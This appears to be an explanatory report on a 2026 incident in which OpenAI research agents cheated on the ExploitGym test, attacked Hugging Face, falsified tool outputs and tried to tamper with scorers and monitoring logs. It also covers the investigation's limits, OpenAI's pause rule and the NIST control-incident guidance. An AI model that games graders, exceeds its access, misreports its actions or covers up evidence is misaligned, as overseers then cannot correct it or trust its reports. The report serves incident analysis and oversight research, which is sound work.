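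OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from advanced AI, to examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they found in six days at OpenAI's offices. They had more than 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' chain of thought, the text a model generates as it works out its next action.

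About 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Greenblatt (2026) reports in a summary that the agents developed a general method of cheating on ExploitGym within four hours. They could therefore already produce answers before the attack began on 11 July. But they wrongly assumed that the scorer would reject any answer clearly obtained by cheating.

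This explains why agents kept investigating after they could produce the answers. The investigators found that the most common reason agents gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it. Other reasons included finding solutions to particular tasks and obtaining credentials or computing resources for the group.

Which fix would help depends on the agents' motive. If they only wanted solutions, keeping solutions off the internet would remove their reason to look for them. It would do much less to stop agents that already had answers and wanted to know whether the scorer would accept them. Telling the agents exactly how the scorer worked might have removed that second motive, but it could also have made cheating easier.

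The mistaken assumption had some basis. In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, one reader pointed out that the public version of the test does penalise answers obtained by an unintended route. The agents may have assumed OpenAI was using that version.

### How far the investigators could trust the evidence

Greenblatt reports that agents deliberately falsified tool outputs in more than 96 transcripts, over 7% of the set. The examples the investigators found were small tests and easy to notice. More careful falsifications would have been harder to find, so 7% is a minimum. The investigators saw no successful change to the underlying source of their transcripts. OpenAI also reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive, but the investigators' remit did not include checking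 OpenAI's report.

The investigators also had more material than they could read themselves. Reading 70,000 messages at one a minute would take nearly 1,170 hours, while three people working eight hours a day for six days have a total of 144 hours. The investigators therefore relied heavily on AI models to read the messages. According to readers in the LessWrong discussion, the model they used most was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident. Greenblatt attributes roughly 5% of the activity to it.

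Those readers quoted a footnote that describes how this could mislead. An AI analyst summarised an agent's malicious and deceptive action without making its nature clear. The investigators asked a second AI analyst to check the case, and it suggested that the first might have overstated how worrying the action was. The investigators found no specific evidence that either analyst had played down the behaviour on purpose. But two copies of a model can make the same mistake, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right.

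Even an accurate chain of thought may not reveal what caused an action. Eurasia Review's opinion article *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* recommends that incident records separate observed behaviour from hypotheses about intent. It warns against using an agent's own explanation in place of network records, tool logs and evidence from the people affected. In this incident, the investigators had stronger evidence that agents had joined the attack than for any explanation of why they did.

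Their conclusion about deception also depends on this kind of evidence. Greenblatt writes that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, and that most efforts to hide cheating were aimed at the automatic scorer. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that catching a harmful action does not show why the model took it, and that worrying behaviour has mostly had benign explanations when studied more closely. In this case, closer study confirmed that the agents cheated but changed the explanation of why they did it.

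The records showed that many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same time on 12 July, but the transcripts did not show what had stopped them. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the investigators suspected that an external process had ended the runs, because they found no discussion of a shared deadline.

### What in training produced the behaviour

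An agent's immediate aim does not explain why it pursued that aim by attacking another company. OpenAI searched records of earlier training for similar behaviour and found several possible causes.

The research model had been trained partly by reinforcement learning. In one training task, an agent had to set a particular time for a social media post, but its interface had no way to do so. The agent got around its restrictions, set the time and received a reward. In another task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a software library obtained the original and copied it, which also earned a reward. Such rewards can teach a model that getting around restrictions works.

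In one training run that contributed to the model, this kind of out-of-bounds probing became more common as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kind, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply. OpenAI suspects that agents generalised from authorised training that rewarded them for working together. The research model was also in training while agents were already using the earlier message board.

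The test itself seems to have made matters worse. No model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%. These tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. A task from this group was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

OpenAI also found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the board. This effect is hard to separate from the effect of impossible tasks, which give an agent both a reason to cheat and more time to look for a way. Giving agents solvable and unsolvable tasks with the same budget would help show how much each factor contributes.

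The training records are similarly ambiguous. A rise in the rate of probing during training could mean that the model learned from rewards to probe its surroundings, or that it was getting better at finding weaknesses.

OpenAI also tested a remedy by running a similar evaluation with the instructions and software it uses in its products. The tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. But the instructions may only suppress a tendency that training produced, and the result does not show which part of training to change.

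### What a root-cause investigation needs

METR published a proposal for investigating such causes on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the incident. According to The Decoder, METR proposed that investigators ask whether the behaviour can be traced to particular training runs, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedies would reliably address its causes. They should also ask whether the agents would have done something worse in slightly different circumstances.

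Answering these questions takes far more access than METR and Redwood's investigators had in July and August.

| What METR's proposal calls for | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | No access to the main model |
| Complete transcripts or working copies of the environments | About 1,300 transcripts, almost all from 7–13 July |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations that OpenAI arranged |
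| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed scope |
| Experiments that remove parts of the training data | Outside the agreed scope |

Experiments of the last kind are called ablations. If researchers suspect that rewards for probing caused the behaviour, they could train one copy of the model on the full data and another without the examples that rewarded probing, then give both copies the same tasks. If the first copy went out of bounds in 30% of runs and the second in 10%, about 60 runs of each would usually be enough to detect the difference. If the rates were 2% and 1%, the researchers would need about 2,300 runs of each. Those figures allow for chance differences between runs, but training is also partly random, so two copies trained on identical data might behave differently. Researchers might need to train several copies of each kind.

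A single ablation can also miss a cause. If rewards for probing and training for persistence were each enough to produce the behaviour, removing only one would leave it unchanged, just as an agent run with two independent errors can still fail after one is fixed. Testing every combination of three possible causes (probing, persistence and collaboration) would require eight versions of the model. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

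Containing the agents made these experiments harder. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted access to it. According to the investigators, OpenAI said that even its own researchers could not use it. This reduced the chance of another incident but also prevented anyone from rerunning the model to test an explanation. Because OpenAI kept the model, it could in principle allow such tests later in a more secure environment.

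Readers on LessWrong criticised the investigation's narrow scope and OpenAI's power to redact the report. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They took no payment, and OpenAI twice invited them back after the two days initially planned. These points support their account of what the agents did, but not any conclusions about training, which the investigators had agreed not to examine.

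### A rule for pausing before anyone knows the cause

OpenAI has since introduced a rule that requires less diagnosis than its responders attempted on 27 June. Automated monitors check agents' reasoning and actions, and OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding worrying behaviour. The safety, security and research teams then have 30 minutes from receiving one of the most serious alerts to determine conclusively that it is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

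Under this rule, tracing an alert to an evaluation should no longer be enough to let the evaluation continue. Staff would have to show that nothing was wrong, which they could not have done in June because agents were misusing the server. But the rule would not help if a responder regarded suspicious behaviour in a hacking test as normal, because they might still call the alert a false alarm.

Pausing also costs money. Suppose the rule leads to 200 pauses a year, and 199 of them are unnecessary and waste $50,000 of computing each. The unnecessary pauses would cost about $10 million, so the rule would be worthwhile only if the remaining pause prevented at least that much damage. OpenAI does not report a false-alarm rate for its monitors, so outsiders cannot do this calculation with real figures.

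OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI already knew what to look for when it made this assessment, as Uber did when it tested its revised software on the Tempe crash. OpenAI also had useful warnings at the time and did not stop the agents, so an earlier alert might not have led anyone to act before the breach.

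In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. In a separate post that month, METR argued that developers should protect the tools that record agents' behaviour as carefully as other security-critical systems, because agents had begun to cover up evidence.

### Other incidents

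Much less is publicly known about most incidents. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes Manifold Security's ledger of 59 publicly reported cases, from July 2025 to September 2026, in which agents took harmful actions that their operators had not intended. Only 24% of the cases (about 14) had a fully disclosed root cause, and 12% had a disclosed model and version. Manifold is an AI security company, so it has a commercial interest in drawing attention to such incidents.

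The 24% figure measures disclosure. Some companies may have found a cause and kept it private, while others may have published a confident explanation that was wrong. Outsiders struggle to check partly because, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, incident reporting relies largely on public data, which leaves out sensitive records such as an agent's chain of thought.

The median delay from the first action in an incident to its disclosure was 70 days. This includes the time companies took to notice the incident, investigate it and decide what to publish, so it does not measure how long diagnosis took. The delay also depends on which event counts as the start of the incident. OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July came 10 days after the breach of Hugging Face, 25 days after agents first took control of the internal server, and 56 days after they first reached the internet through it.

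In some other cases, nobody noticed for months. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at Mitiga says that one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to police in Philadelphia on 18 July and that the company did not detect it for 72 days. Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May. Like Manifold, Mitiga sells security services. But if the dates are right, much of the delay in the Philadelphia case came before anyone noticed the problem, and the basic facts may have been easy to establish once somebody looked at the right log.

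Like accident reports, a ledger of public cases cannot show how often agents behave this way. The UK AI Security Institute published a more useful count from its own tests. Agents took unauthorised actions outside the exercise in 10 of 122 runs in July (about 8%), and investigators found no resulting harm, according to Eurasia Review. The institute had allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards, so this rate does not apply to ordinary products.

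### The October 2026 guidance

On 16 October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents that arise while developers train or test highly capable agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains the main new term, "control incident", as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits on a task or its arrangements for human oversight. A near-miss stops short of this but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

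"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to act, so deciding whether an event meets the definition requires some diagnosis. Suppose an agent sends private files to an outside address. This could be a control incident if the agent acted on its own initiative, but not if it was following an instruction that an attacker had hidden in a web page. The files would leave by the same route in either case, so responders may have to search everything the agent read before they can classify the event.

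Developers can respond to an incident before they classify it. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that developers should have policies for shutting agents down after unintended activity, a failure of controls, or a monitor outage. They should also preserve model weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour) and the environments in which agents were working, as far as an investigation needs them. This would let a developer stop an agent and still investigate why it misbehaved.

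Before restarting, developers should check that their monitors, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work. OpenAI had blocked the known weaknesses before it resumed testing on 7 July, but the agents found another. A broader check might have revealed it, although no check can rule out every unknown weakness. The guidance also recommends that senior leaders accept the risk before a run resumes. This would work better if those leaders knew what earlier responders had seen.

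An incident may be hard to reproduce even with the model and environment intact. An AI system can produce different outputs under similar conditions, according to a NIST workshop report published in November and summarised in ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. If an agent misbehaves in one run out of 50, investigators who repeat the task 20 times have only about a 33% chance of seeing it happen again, and would need about 150 runs to raise that chance to 95%. Workshop participants also warned that agents' failures may unfold faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. NIST plans to revise its general guidance on incident response to cover unintended behaviour by AI systems as well as attacks on them.
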